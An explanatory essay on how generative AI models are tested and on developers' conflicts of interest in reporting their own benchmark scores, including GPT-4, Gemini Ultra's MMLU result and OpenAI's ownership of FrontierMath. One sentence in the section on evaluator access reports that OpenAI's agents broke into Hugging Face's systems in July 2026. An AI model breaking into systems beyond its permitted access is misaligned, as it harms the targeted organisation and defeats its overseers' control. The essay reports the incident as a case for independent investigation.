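# Who controls the testing of generative AI: developers' conflicts of interest in measuring their own models

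## How generative AI models are tested and who supplies each part of a test

Generative AI models are computer systems that produce text, program code, images and other material on request. A developer (the company that trains and sells a model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta) builds one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model does well on huge amounts of data. Nobody specifies in advance everything the finished model will be able to do, so people find out by testing it. In this field, "capability" means what a model can do, as inferred from its performance on tests or in use.

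Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) already inform marketing material, procurement guidelines and public policy.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results, because developers hold the data, logs and model access. The scholar Gabriel Grill has argued that this control, combined with developers' financial interest in good results, undermines the capability claims they publish. How far this is true depends on how a test works.

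### One score from start to finish

OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5 correctly answered 85.7% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Few AI tests are simpler, but someone still had to write the questions, get access to the model, write the software that put the questions to it, pay for the computing, mark the answers and decide what to publish.

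Who does each of these things depends mostly on the status of the model. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls or approves, and outsiders send it requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, usually for a fee per unit of text. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. An unreleased model is available only to its developer and to whomever the developer lets in. The usual arrangement looks like this:

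| Step | Closed model | Open-weight model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, but the developer chooses which tests to run |
| Access to the model | Developer, through its API | Anyone with the hardware, or a hosting company | Developer, by invitation |
| Software around the model | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | Developer, or an invited evaluator with a few days to prepare |
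| Computing | Evaluator pays the developer's price, or uses free credits | Evaluator pays a hosting company or uses its own chips | Developer |
| Grading | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | Developer, or an invited evaluator |
| Publication | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | Developer; invited evaluators publish under an agreement |

Outsiders have the most control over the questions, but they can lose it quickly because public questions spread across the web, and developers train their models on web text. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It inflates the score because the model can recall an answer without working it out. *BYOB*, an article on benchmark design, describes how OpenAI checked for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI gave three models (its own GPT-5.2,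 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) only a task's ID and a brief hint. All three could reproduce the original fix from memory, including variable names and comments that appear nowhere in the problem description.

The standard defence against models being trained on test material is a held-out set, meaning test questions or answers that developers have not seen. For the First Proof project, eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished work, so no model could have been trained on them. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2024 review of 17 benchmarks for AI agents, in which seven had no held-out set and five more held out the wrong kind of task. Even with a held-out set, the evaluator has to send the questions to the model, and for a closed model that usually means sending them to the developer or a cloud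 company working with it. After that, the secrecy of the set depends partly on what those companies do with the requests they receive.

Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With question-and-answer access, an evaluator sends a request and reads the reply, which is all that GPQA Diamond requires. Access to internals lets the evaluator examine the weights and the computation that turns a question into an answer. Researchers from the firm Goodfire, one of the outside evaluators that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026, are to analyse model internals to monitor OpenAI's training runs. Access to training records covers the data and procedures that produced the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The nonprofit evaluator METR then asked for outside experts to have access to training records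 in serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wanted to know whether particular training had caused the misbehaviour, which a model's replies alone may not show.

A tester's access also limits checks for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Someone with question-and-answer access can sometimes catch a model reproducing a memorized solution, but cannot establish that the solution was absent from its training data. Training records could come much closer to establishing that. Open weights don't solve this problem, since a developer can publish a model's weights and keep its training data private.

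Evaluators are often short of time when they test unreleased models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes how OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the model Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard it reports against, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

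### The software around the model

A model is always tested through a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. For GPQA Diamond, the harness is little more than a sentence telling the model how to format its answer, plus a few settings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, found in its post *Why benchmarking is hard* that four widely used code libraries all set up this harness differently. The average score of one open-weight model ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting, a difference that is not statistically significant on only 198 questions.

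Harnesses matter far more in agentic benchmarks, where the model works through many steps, running commands and correcting itself. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI puts the effect of switching harness at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. The effect was even larger in a test by the Princeton University team behind *HAL*, a public leaderboard for agents. The team first used its own harness to test Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which asks an agent to reproduce results from research papers. The model did much better when the team switched to a harness that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. After also correcting a few grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved.

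Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computing power to get a model's best performance. Developers know their own models, which gives them an advantage that need not be dishonest. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that using its own API implementation instead of the standard format raised its model's score on one customer-service benchmark by 23 percentage points. An outsider using the standard format would have underestimated the model. But a developer can also tune a harness to the quirks of a particular benchmark, which raises the score without making the model more useful. Outsiders may be unable to tell this tuning from legitimate elicitation. Epoch AI advises using one standard harness to compare models and the leading products to find out what the best systems can do, so the same model can have two legitimate scores.

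When a model's weights are open, a hosting company can run it for the test instead of the developer. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts and found differences for every model. Some hosts cut answers short. One never received the correct setting for how long OpenAI's open model should reason, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The test machine's memory limit can also affect results. Anthropic found that when a test system enforces limits too strictly, a brief spike in memory use can kill a task that would otherwise have succeeded.

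Grading is simple for GPQA Diamond, where a short program can pick the chosen letter out of the reply. Coding benchmarks run the model's code against a set of tests. Other benchmarks use a second AI model as the judge, and the choice of judge can shift the score noticeably. All of these methods can let mistakes through. On tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which MiniMax reported its gain, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the creators' original version.

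The last step is publication. A developer usually reports its own tests in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks at release, and it can change its method from one card to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives examples. OpenAI scored its models on a mathematics contest by their most common answer over repeated attempts, using 64 attempts for o1 but 8 for o3. Anthropic switched back and forth between averaging 5 runs and 10 on GPQA. Neither change is improper, but each makes it harder to compare a company's new model with its old one, as most readers of a launch announcement want to do.

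### What a test costs, and how few companies build the leading models

Researchers could run the older language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours. In 2022 a Stanford team spent $38,000 on API fees and used 20,000 hours on specialised chips to put 30 models through its test suite, HELM, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let the team run their models free, as Weidinger and colleagues note. Researchers then found that a small sample of the questions gave nearly the same ranking with a hundredth of the computing. Sampling saves much less when testing agents, where Hugging Face puts the best saving at 2 to 3.5 times.

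Testing has become more expensive. Princeton spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine agent benchmarks, once each. Because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, a credible score requires repeated runs, and running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Evaluating one agent once on PaperBench, where it has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. *EarthVerse* (2026), a set of earth-science tasks, cost $3,272 to run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and $2,502 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but $44 on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass over a programming benchmark with images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models, and a team developing an agent may need dozens of passes.

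Some tests are cheap to run. *CFAgentBench* (2026) consists of forty tasks in construction finance, and running all of them five times costs under $3 on an open-weight model and an estimated $57 on Claude Opus 4.8. Cost does keep outsiders from running long tasks on the newest closed models enough times to trust the results, and these tests bear most directly on claims about the most advanced models.

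Cost affects how outsiders test models and who does the testing. For *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays world events, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through subscriptions of about $220 a month because they estimated that the same work through the API might cost ten times as much. The research therefore depends on prices that the developers can change. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that costs have shifted independent testing from universities to private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have the capital to test many models.

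Some evaluators rely on free credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects, one of which used credits from OpenAI to test OpenAI and Anthropic models. Every project that depended on outside resources faced a time limit, and teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the resources reached partial independence at most. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between controlling resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence.

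Epoch AI currently scores 264 models in its capabilities index, but few companies make the most capable ones. Of the ten models in *EarthVerse*'s cost comparison, which leaves out models without a comparable list price, the five with the highest scores all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. When METR assessed the risks of companies' most capable internal models in early 2026, four companies supplied them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The list includes only companies that agreed to take part, so it is a rough guide to the leading developers, not a ranking. Six companies signed the White House's voluntary safety document in September 2026, including Nvidia, which is mainly a chip maker. There are also few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

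### Stakes, bias and results that nobody can check

A conflict of interest exists when the person or body making a judgement stands to gain from a particular outcome. A developer that measures its own model therefore has a conflict of interest, however carefully it works. Showing that the developer's figures are wrong, or that nobody can know whether they are right, requires separate evidence.

Outsiders can sometimes check developers' scores for bias, meaning error that leans in one direction. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, using models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch AI's run. None of the eight published scores differed significantly from Epoch AI's. This is decent evidence against gross inflation, but Epoch AI's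 own scores are uncertain enough that the comparison would probably miss an exaggeration smaller than about four to six points. Developers supplied seven of the eight published scores, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. That could reflect slight bias, better elicitation, or luck. GPQA Diamond is also an easy case, because outsiders can run the test themselves and would probably catch a developer that inflated its score.

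Testers can also introduce bias when they have no stake in the result. Princeton's harness understated what Claude Opus 4.5 could do, though Princeton was not selling a rival model. Bias can also be unintentional. Kalkar and colleagues draw on forensic science, which had to develop safeguards because examiners with expertise and good intentions still saw what they expected to see. Even an honest engineer introduces bias by improving the harness only until the score looks right.

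Whether others can check a result is separate from whether the developer has a stake in it. Before GPT-5's release, only OpenAI and those it gave access could reproduce the model's GPQA Diamond score. After the release, Epoch AI could run the test itself, although OpenAI's stake in the score had not changed.

Outsiders also have a stake in how models are tested. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations such as the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which would presumably gain from the rules on outside evaluation that they recommend. Anyone can check their argument and its sources, but outsiders can check a score on an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access to repeat the test.

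## The GPT-4 and Gemini launches of 2023 and the conflict-of-interest argument

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and introduced it largely through its results on exams written for people. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists results on more than thirty tests, including the American bar exam, university entrance exams and three levels of sommelier theory. The abstract mentions the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. OpenAI placed that score at about the 90th percentile of human candidates. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, near the 10th.

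OpenAI published bad results too. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved 3 of 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a site where programmers practise, and scored 2 out of 5 on an American school exam in English literature. A company that only wanted to flatter its model would have left these results out, although none of them appear in the abstract.

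The report also describes contamination of the training data with test problems. GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems during training, so OpenAI scored each exam again without them and reported the lower score. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, in the training data, so it left that benchmark out of the results. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI on all of this. The company withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power behind it, the make-up of its training data and its training method, citing competition and safety.

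The bar exam percentile was easier to check, and it fell when the researcher Martínez recalculated it with more representative comparison groups. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training language models for the same exam, summarises his re-analysis, published in 2023. GPT-4 was at the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July and the 45th among qualified attorneys, but only the 15th among attorneys on the written parts. Martínez did not need OpenAI's help, because recalculating a percentile takes only the model's score and data on human candidates. Katz and colleagues, like OpenAI, had earlier reported a result near the 90th percentile.

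### Gemini Ultra's 90%

Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023. The launch relied heavily on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google presented the MMLU score as a measure of "general" capability, as Gabriel Grill notes in *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), and compared the 90% scored by its largest model, Gemini Ultra, with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU. Ultra scored 90.04%, and MMLU's creators put expert performance at 89.8%.

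The two models' scores came from different methods. OpenAI got its 86.4% with five-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains five solved examples before the real question and the model answers by picking a letter. Google got its 90.04% with a new procedure it calls uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought, a chain of thought being reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The model attempts each question 32 times with written reasoning, and the most common answer counts if enough of the attempts agree. Otherwise, Google uses the answer the model gives without written reasoning.

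Suppose the threshold is 60%, so at least 20 of the 32 attempts must agree. If 25 attempts choose B, the answer is B. If 14 choose B and 11 choose C, the model uses its direct answer instead, which might be D. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions that did not count towards the final score.

Google also put GPT-4 through this procedure, using OpenAI's API, and published the results. The MMLU scores below all appear in Google's report:

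| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, then the question | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) | GPT-4 by 2.7 points |
| One direct answer, the fallback in Google's procedure | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 reasoned attempts, without the fallback | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| 32 reasoned attempts, with the fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

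The launch comparison set Gemini Ultra's score from the bottom row against GPT-4's from the top row, which gave Ultra a lead of 3.6 points. When both models are tested with the procedure Google devised, the lead is 2.7 points. GPT-4 is ahead in the other three rows. Ultra's margin over the human experts, about a quarter of a point, also depends on Google's procedure.

Google's claims were not false. Readers could work out the fair comparison from the appendix, and Google's procedure, which used 32 attempts and a tuned fallback rule, is a legitimate way to get better answers out of a model. But most people use a chatbot very differently, and readers of the announcement could not see how much the result depended on the procedure. Outsiders also can't tell whether Google tried several procedures before choosing one that suited Gemini so well.

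The two models were close in other comparisons in the same report. On four text benchmarks (competition mathematics, a set of hard reasoning tasks, a coding test that Google wrote itself, and translation), Google ran GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra with the same number of examples in the prompt. Ultra led on all four by a point or less. Margins like these helped Google say that Ultra set a new record on 30 of 32 benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google writes that Ultra's 94.4% beat an earlier score of 92% that used the same prompting technique. According to Google's own table, Ultra's score came from a vote over 32 attempts, while GPT-4's came from ordinary prompting with five examples.

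Google was also sometimes stricter with itself than it had to be. To see how far training data can move a score, it gave Gemini Ultra a hundred extra training steps on web pages that correspond to the training set of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Ultra's score rose to 96.0%, above the 95.3% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, but Google published 87.8% as its main result. Only Google could have run this experiment, because nobody else had the model and its training data.

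### "Sparks" and a version nobody else could test

In the same month as the GPT-4 launch, fourteen Microsoft researchers, including Bubeck and Chandrasekaran, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper contended that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people do. The researchers had studied an early GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. According to BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), they had six months with an unrestricted version, before OpenAI tuned the model for release, while they worked on building it into Microsoft's Bing search engine. The host of Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast, which interviewed Bubeck, called this the "extraordinary privilege of early access".

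Microsoft therefore had a product that depended on GPT-4 when its staff assessed how intelligent the model was. Bubeck and colleagues put special emphasis on finding the model's limitations, but other researchers could not repeat their work because OpenAI sold access only to a tuned version of GPT-4, not the version in the paper. This is a bigger obstacle than any in the MMLU case, where Google published the scores readers needed to correct its headline.

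Access would have settled only part of the dispute, because researchers had no agreed test for AGI. Two researchers with identical transcripts could still disagree about whether they showed signs of general intelligence or a good imitation of it.

### Grill's argument

Grill, a researcher at the University of Michigan, used these launches as his main examples. His argument has four steps:

1. Only a few companies have the money and computing infrastructure to build the largest models.
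2. The same companies control the infrastructure for testing them. They decide who gets access, and outsiders can't see much of how the models work.
3. These companies gain from good results, which bring attention, scientific legitimacy and investment.
4. Outsiders therefore often have to decide whom to trust, because they can't check the claims themselves.

The money at stake in the third step can be very large. Grill notes that one mistake by Google's chatbot Bard during a product showcase wiped roughly $100 billion off the company's value in a day. He uses "Sparks" to make the fourth step. Critics objected that they lacked the data to verify the paper's claims and that its notion of intelligence was simplistic. Without a way to disprove the claims, Grill writes, readers can only choose between trusting the paper and trusting its critics. His argument doesn't require companies to lie. He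 concludes that the public often has no way to find out whether a company's claims are accurate.

Grill goes beyond conflicts of interest and describes capabilities as "contested constructions". On this view, people construct claims about what a model can do by choosing tasks, prompts and scoring rules and publicising the results, rather than simply measuring a fixed property. Others dispute these claims, often by designing the test differently. One of his examples is "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Researchers re-examined several papers that reported such abilities and found that the choice of metric and the amount of test data had made the improvement look sudden.

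A modest version of this view is hard to reject. In the MMLU table, two models swap places when the method changes. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position from measurement theory in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. Most of them work at Microsoft Research, which also produced "Sparks". They treat capabilities as abstract concepts, like democracy or ideology, that nobody can observe directly. A researcher has to define the concept explicitly, build an instrument to fit the definition, and then check whether the resulting numbers mean what they are supposed to. Google skipped most of these steps with its "general" label, going from a very broad idea to a multiple-choice test with little in between.

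A stronger version of the argument would be that there is nothing to find out beyond what the people with power establish. Grill's proposals don't fit that version well. He wants governments to fund independent testing, which he says can provide understanding and uncover harms. That only makes sense if some tests get closer to the truth than others. The modest version also leaves more room for agreement. The claim that GPT-4 beats Gemini Ultra on MMLU with five-shot prompting depends on human choices, but two laboratories that make the same choices should get nearly the same answer.

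Grill suggests replacing "accuracy" with a more modest term, such as "test agreement", in public communication. Google would then report in its headline that Gemini Ultra agreed with MMLU's answer key on 90% of the questions, which is more precise but less exciting.

He also argues that companies rely on unpaid and underpaid people for much of their testing. Researchers write benchmarks and compete on leaderboards for recognition. Subcontractors, many of them badly paid, rate a model's answers and look for offensive ones. Users report errors in the products they use, and Wikipedia volunteers write text that ends up in test sets. In a small example from the GPT-4 report, OpenAI took 5,214 prompts that users had submitted to its products and showed labellers the answers of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without telling them which was which. The labellers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts,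 which gave OpenAI a figure for its launch.

Grill draws on news reports, social media and earlier scholarship, so he can't say how much of the testing depends on such labour or what it is worth. Some of the people he describes also benefit from the work, since he notes that researchers write benchmarks to publish papers and attract funding. The labour argument is also in tension with his claim about control, because if academics write many of the tests, the companies do not hold the whole testing infrastructure. Grill's best answer would be that outsiders supply many of the parts, but the companies still decide which results to announce.

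### Where "exclusive" fits

Grill writes that companies hold "the exclusive means to create extensive knowledge claims about these systems". This is too strong for models that anyone can query. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4, and Google, a rival that stood to gain if GPT-4 did badly, was one of the customers that tested it. Google's best MMLU result for GPT-4 was 87.3%, nearly a point higher than OpenAI's own. Martínez also corrected GPT-4's bar exam percentile, and Epoch AI reran the GPQA Diamond benchmark.

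The word "extensive" makes the claim more defensible. Long agent tasks are expensive to run repeatedly, and a developer doesn't have to pay its own API prices. Outsiders can check any single claim about a released model but may be unable to match the range of tests its developer runs.

Grill's argument is much stronger for unreleased models, such as the version of GPT-4 tested in "Sparks", and for internal records, such as the training data outsiders would need to rule out contamination. Some tests are also private. Google wrote its coding benchmark Natural2Code in-house, from material that was not on the web, to keep the questions out of training data. That is a sound reason for secrecy, but nobody outside Google can rerun the test while the questions stay private. OpenAI later paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and owns it.

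Launches still mix tests that outsiders can repeat with tests that they can't. In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) studied how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta market their models. OpenAI's web page for the August 2025 launch of GPT-5 showed scores on two tests written by outsiders, a school mathematics competition and GPQA Diamond, and on an internal benchmark of "economically important tasks". An outsider with API access could repeat the first two, but would need OpenAI's questions to repeat the third.

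Zhang and colleagues argue that this kind of marketing presents human life as a set of marketable skills whether or not its claims are true, so they doubt that better testing would solve the problem. If they are right, correcting GPT-4's bar exam percentile does little to counter the idea that a lawyer's work is whatever the bar exam measures. But their objection is about how capability claims affect society, and it doesn't affect whether an independent score is more reliable than a company's.

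### Whether a stake in the result changes the result

Grill's paper establishes that companies have a conflict of interest but does not measure how much it affects their results. For AI models, there is little evidence on this. When Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, the differences slightly favoured the developers but were too small to distinguish from chance.

Medicine has far more evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed earlier comparisons of drug and device studies for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. Compared with other studies, those funded by the manufacturer reported favourable results on effectiveness about 27% more often and reached favourable overall conclusions about 34% more often. Yet the company-funded studies did about as well on most standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients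 to treatments, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment.

So the tilt probably came from choices that those checks don't cover, such as what to compare the new drug with and which findings to emphasise. The same was true of the Gemini launch, where each number was accurate and the advantage came from Google's choice of which two to compare. A reviewer who only reran Gemini Ultra with Google's procedure would presumably have got about 90% and found nothing wrong.

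AI testing leaves plenty of room for choices like this. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2026), a position paper, reports experiments in which a model's reported performance depended strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. A company can therefore get a flattering result without inventing anything if it has several defensible options and a reason to prefer one.

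The comparison with medicine has limits. Drug companies may fund trials mainly for products they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results even if the trials were unbiased. Repeating a drug trial also takes years and new patients, whereas anyone can rerun a multiple-choice test on a released model within days. The medical figures are a reason to expect some tilt in company-reported scores, but they don't show how large it is.

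### Two replies from the companies' side

One reply is that developers know their models best, which is partly true. Google knew which web pages to add to raise its HellaSwag score, and OpenAI could search GPT-4's training data for exam questions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about how much AI systems now speed up AI research in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study. They write that the leading laboratories are "best positioned to track this internally" and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

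Sarma and colleagues do not extend this to testing in general. They want organisations outside the leading laboratories to run continuing evaluations of what models can do, partly because public benchmarks quickly become unreliable through contamination and developers optimising for them. (RAND's researchers directed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the laboratories concerned, to draft most of the study, and checked the facts themselves.) The two positions are compatible. Inside knowledge is a good reason to have developers take part in a test and explain how to get the best out of a model, but it doesn't show that they should also choose the comparison and decide what to publish.

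The other reply is that a company caught inflating its scores loses the trust of customers and investors, so it has good reason to be honest. Bard's $100 billion mistake shows that investors can punish a visible failure severely. Google also drew criticism for a Gemini demonstration video that misled viewers about how fast the model responded.

How well the fear of embarrassment keeps developers honest depends on whether outsiders can catch a misleading result. It should deter a false score on a public benchmark, because a rival with API access could expose it within days. It does much less to deter a flattering comparison disclosed in an appendix, because the company can defend every number. Nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could have run the tests needed to catch an exaggeration about the early version of GPT-4 in "Sparks". The fear of embarrassment can also make companies less open.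 If one bad answer can cost a company $100 billion, it has a strong reason to show the public only what it has already seen the model do well.

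## FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for and owns

Epoch AI, the research organisation that reran GPQA Diamond, introduced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than sixty mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch AI kept almost all of them unpublished so that they would not appear in models' training data. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025).

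Each problem has an answer that a program can check, usually an exact number or formula, so nobody has to read a proof. The answers are too elaborate to guess. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture by a mathematician who wrote some of the problems, reproduces one by the number theorist Ken Ono, and its answer is a whole number of about seventy digits. Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers by difficulty. Tiers 1 to 3 originally held 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 followed in 2025 with fifty research-level problems, and Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to its Berkeley headquarters to write for it.

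Keeping questions secret prevents contamination only if developers can't see them either. OpenAI could see most of FrontierMath.

### What the contract gave OpenAI

In January 2025, after complaints about how little it had disclosed, Epoch AI published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. According to the post, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems. It could see the statements and solutions of all of them except a planned held-out set of 50. OpenAI would also own those 50, but would receive only their statements.

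Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It may not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, and it needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

These terms left Epoch AI free to publish scores that OpenAI disliked, and it later did so. But OpenAI could run the benchmark on its own models whenever it wanted, including small experimental ones, and see whether a change in training had raised the score. This gave it an advantage over Google and Anthropic, which could only get a score through Epoch AI.

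OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this promise was verbal. A promise about training may not cover using the problems to choose between versions of a model, which can also fit the model to the test. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders had no way to check this.

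OpenAI's money helped get the benchmark made. Hundreds of original problems from professional mathematicians are expensive, and Epoch AI says it approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI. Nat Friedman funded an earlier pilot.

### When the public and the mathematicians found out

Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but the announcement did not name OpenAI. Epoch AI received permission before 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, against 2% for the best earlier model. The same day, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not disclose in the footnote that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

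This was the information readers most needed to judge the 25.2%, because OpenAI had run the test itself, on a model nobody else could use, with problems and solutions it had on file. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on "the holdout set we are developing". The held-out set was therefore unfinished when OpenAI announced its score, and Epoch AI was still finalising it in late January. Yet Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch AI, had described the set as already existing. The economist Paul Romer criticised these muddled statements and OpenAI's ownership of even the held-out questions, and called the episode "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

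Epoch AI has also given different accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI "should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent", particularly with the people writing the problems, which implies that the contract restricted what it could tell them. In its January post, Epoch AI wrote that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but that many of them were unaware of this. Both accounts can be true if Epoch AI was free to mention an AI company but not to say which one. In that case, the contract prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI, but Epoch AI was responsible for many contributors not knowing that an AI company was involved at all.

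Most contributors believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a post on the forum LessWrong that The Decoder cites. Some might have refused to write problems for an AI developer, or asked for more money. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath. The result, published on 18 April, was closer to 10% than to the 25% OpenAI had announced, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The smaller o3-mini showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported that it scored 32% when it could run Python code, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online post from early 2025. But Epoch AI's April ranking placed it slightly ahead of o3 and behind o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%.

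Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests. Its page for the benchmark's first version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, says the difference may be due to OpenAI using more computing power, a stronger harness, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's staff gave a fourth reason, that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had tested.

More computing very likely mattered, because a model that gets several attempts at a problem, or more room to reason, solves more problems. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, the model solved six problems each time but eight different problems in total. Epoch AI's 10% score for o3 in April 2025 may also understate what even the released model could do, because the test then allowed about a tenth of the text that it allows now. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the amount that a model may read and write on each problem to a million tokens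 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), because models kept running out.

The harness is harder to assess because OpenAI published too little about its own. Access to Python can't be the whole difference, since Epoch AI's harness also lets models run Python code. But Epoch AI's harness sets limits, such as 30 seconds for each run and no memory between runs, and OpenAI's restrictions may have been looser.

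The choice of problems probably explains less of the gap in scores. OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems and Epoch AI on 290. If o3 solved 25.2% of the 180, it solved about 45. If the larger set kept all 180 and o3 failed every new problem, it would still have solved 45 of 290, or about 16%. For its score to fall to 10%, o3 must also have failed problems it had solved before, or the larger set must have dropped some of them.

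The released model appears to have been weaker. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the production version of o3 for cost, speed and general usefulness. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its ARC-AGI benchmark, described the released versions as smaller.

OpenAI never released the December version, so nobody outside the company can work out how much each reason contributed. But according to BusinessGhana, OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matches Epoch AI's. The 25.2% was therefore probably a real result for an expensive setup that customers couldn't buy, and OpenAI's marketing presented it as o3's score. Google had done much the same with Gemini Ultra's MMLU score.

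The headline misled people who knew the benchmark well. Because o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, Glazer had expected it to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that o3-mini, which had a similar score, was nowhere near that standard.

### Did seeing the problems help?

The discrepancy over o3 doesn't show whether OpenAI gained anything from its access to the problems. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the 290 problems in Epoch AI's test, so if the released o3 had memorised them, it should have scored far above 10%. This counts against memorisation in the released model, but it is little evidence about the December version or subtler uses of the problems.

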